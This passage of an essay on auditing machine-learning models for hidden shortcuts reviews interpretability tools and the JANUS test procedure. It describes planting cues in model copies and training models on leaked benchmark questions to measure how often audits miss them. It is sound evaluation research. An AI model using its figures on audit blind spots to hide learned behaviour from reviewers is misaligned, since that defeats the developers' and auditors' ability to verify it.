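- The sparse autoencoders came ready-made from the original model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite evidence that the concepts an autoencoder finds depend on the text used to train it. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-style text, didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

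Pando's result is a good reason not to rely on these tools without further evidence, though it isn't strictly a bound. The evidence is weakest for the sparse autoencoders, which might do better if researchers trained them on the audited model.

### Replacing the tools or checking their suggestions

Researchers disagree about what to do with tools that miss so much. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from their hospital-tag experiments that the field may need "a completely different paradigm of methods". For now, they advise using existing explanations to test for a visible cue the user already suspects. Their experiments covered only image networks and three kinds of explanation, so the results aren't evidence against other tools, such as those that generate an image of the cue from scratch.

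Others see the tools as a source of hypotheses to check. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are especially promising for discovering concepts the user doesn't already know, even though results from using them to act on known concepts have often been disappointing. Pando doesn't settle whether they are useful for discovery, because its auditors started with a complete list of the possible cues.

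Treating a tool's output as a hypothesis deals well with false alarms, which take only the time needed to check them, but it doesn't help with shortcuts the tool misses. A tool that suggests one real shortcut in every 20 ideas could be well worth using, yet an auditor would learn almost nothing when it suggested none.

Lee and colleagues instead want explanations of a model to meet scientific standards by being falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Attention weights fail all three, while sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two.

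One of their examples shows why such claims are hard to settle. Suppose a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article, and an auditor finds a neuron that controls this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. The auditor can't tell which it is from data in which the two always coincide, but can by testing the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

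The same approach can make a clean verdict testable by adding a prediction, which "We found no shortcut" lacks. For example, auditors could predict that accuracy on pre-puberty hands will be about the same at a hospital that doesn't tag its X-rays, and a test at that hospital could prove them wrong.

### What an auditor can do

The auditor's first job is to look for data that breaks likely correlations, which doesn't require knowing the cue. Images from another hospital or scanner may break several at once, as may cropping the borders or erasing all text. If accuracy drops, something is wrong, but the cause may be a real difference between patients or damage from the editing rather than a shortcut. Stable accuracy is evidence only about the correlations the new data breaks.

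An auditor should test a suggested shortcut, whether it came from a tool or a person, on examples that played no part in suggesting it. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, built a procedure for this called JANUS. It starts with a list of properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the model's error rates on examples with and without each one. It then shuffles the property labels at random to see how large a gap chance can produce. JANUS retests the gaps that stand out on a second set of examples and confirms a gap only if it has the same direction there and is at least ten percentage points.

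JANUS confirmed a large, deliberate effect in a test where a language model had to find codes in linked tables. The model failed on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups, compared with 7.5% of the others. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed none of 48 candidate properties.

To test how informative those clean results were, Repantis and colleagues ran simulations in which one property raised the error rate by 15 points. With sample sizes like those of the two benchmarks, JANUS confirmed that property in 9.7% and 3.8% of runs. For the first benchmark, it reported at least one false pattern in 2.6% of runs with no real effect. If the probability of a 15-point gap was 50% before the audit, a clean result on that benchmark lowers it to only about 48%. The researchers therefore say they can't rule out gaps of this size.

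More data would help, since the first benchmark sample had only 150 questions, but the ten-point minimum would still cause audits to miss some gaps. If the true gap is exactly ten points, the measured gap will fall below ten about half the time, however many examples there are. An auditor who cares about ten-point gaps needs to set the minimum lower.

Simulations like these measure the effect of sample size, but they can't show whether a test is measuring the wrong thing. An auditor needs planted controls to find that out. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) gives an example from a related problem, detecting whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The audit compared each model's accuracy on the published questions with its accuracy on newly written paraphrases, and found no sign that any of five open models had seen the questions.

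They then trained four other models on leaked questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording, but also by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference, about six points, so it misses an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval from 50% to 113%). The clean results for the five open models are therefore much less reassuring than they would have looked without these controls.

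For shortcuts, the controls could be copies of the audited model, each with one planted cue. Separate copies stop the cues from interfering with one another and keep them out of the model people will use. A planted cue could still weaken a natural shortcut in the same copy, much as some planted errors corrected natural ones. Other copies should get the same extra training without a cue, to measure false alarms. The people running the tools shouldn't know which copies are which. The training recipe can change how visible a planted behaviour is, so mixing the cue into ordinary training data would be better than adding it in a short burst at the end. An outside auditor without access to the weights or training data would need the developer's help to make these copies.

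Even so, the copies will probably contain most of the original's natural shortcuts. If the tool reports something other than the planted cue, the auditor should check it before counting it as a false alarm, because it may be one of the natural shortcuts the audit was meant to find.

Some evidence suggests that controls can predict how well an audit will work. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), measurements on calibration cases explained 83% to 98% of the variation in audits' detection power on held-out cases. But estimates of how much data an audit needed, based on the same measurements, were too low in all nine settings that qualified for the test, at 54% to 86% of the required amount. Auditors should therefore test their controls with the same amount of data as the real audit, rather than extrapolate from a different amount.

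The last step is to report the detection and false-alarm rates with the verdict. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* warns that a detection rate without a false-alarm rate doesn't carry over to another setting. An invented report on the bone-age network might read: "We found no shortcut. In copies of this network, reviewers who didn't know the cue found 18 of 20 planted tags and three of 20 planted blurs. They raised false alarms on two of 20 copies without a planted cue."

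With a prior of 50% for each kind of shortcut, a clean audit lowers the probability of a tag shortcut to 10% and of a blur shortcut only to 49%. The 10% is uncertain because finding 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 68%, which would raise the probability to 26%. Natural tags may also be harder to find than planted ones. Opoku and Banahene handle a similar mismatch, between their control questions and the real benchmark, by showing how the conclusion changes as the assumed mismatch grows. Here, if reviewers would find only 60% of natural tag shortcuts, the probability after a clean audit would be 31%.

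The controls include only cues that someone thought of, so the report contains no detection rate for other kinds of cue. After a clean audit, the auditor therefore has little basis for moving far from their prior about whether the model uses shortcuts of those kinds.
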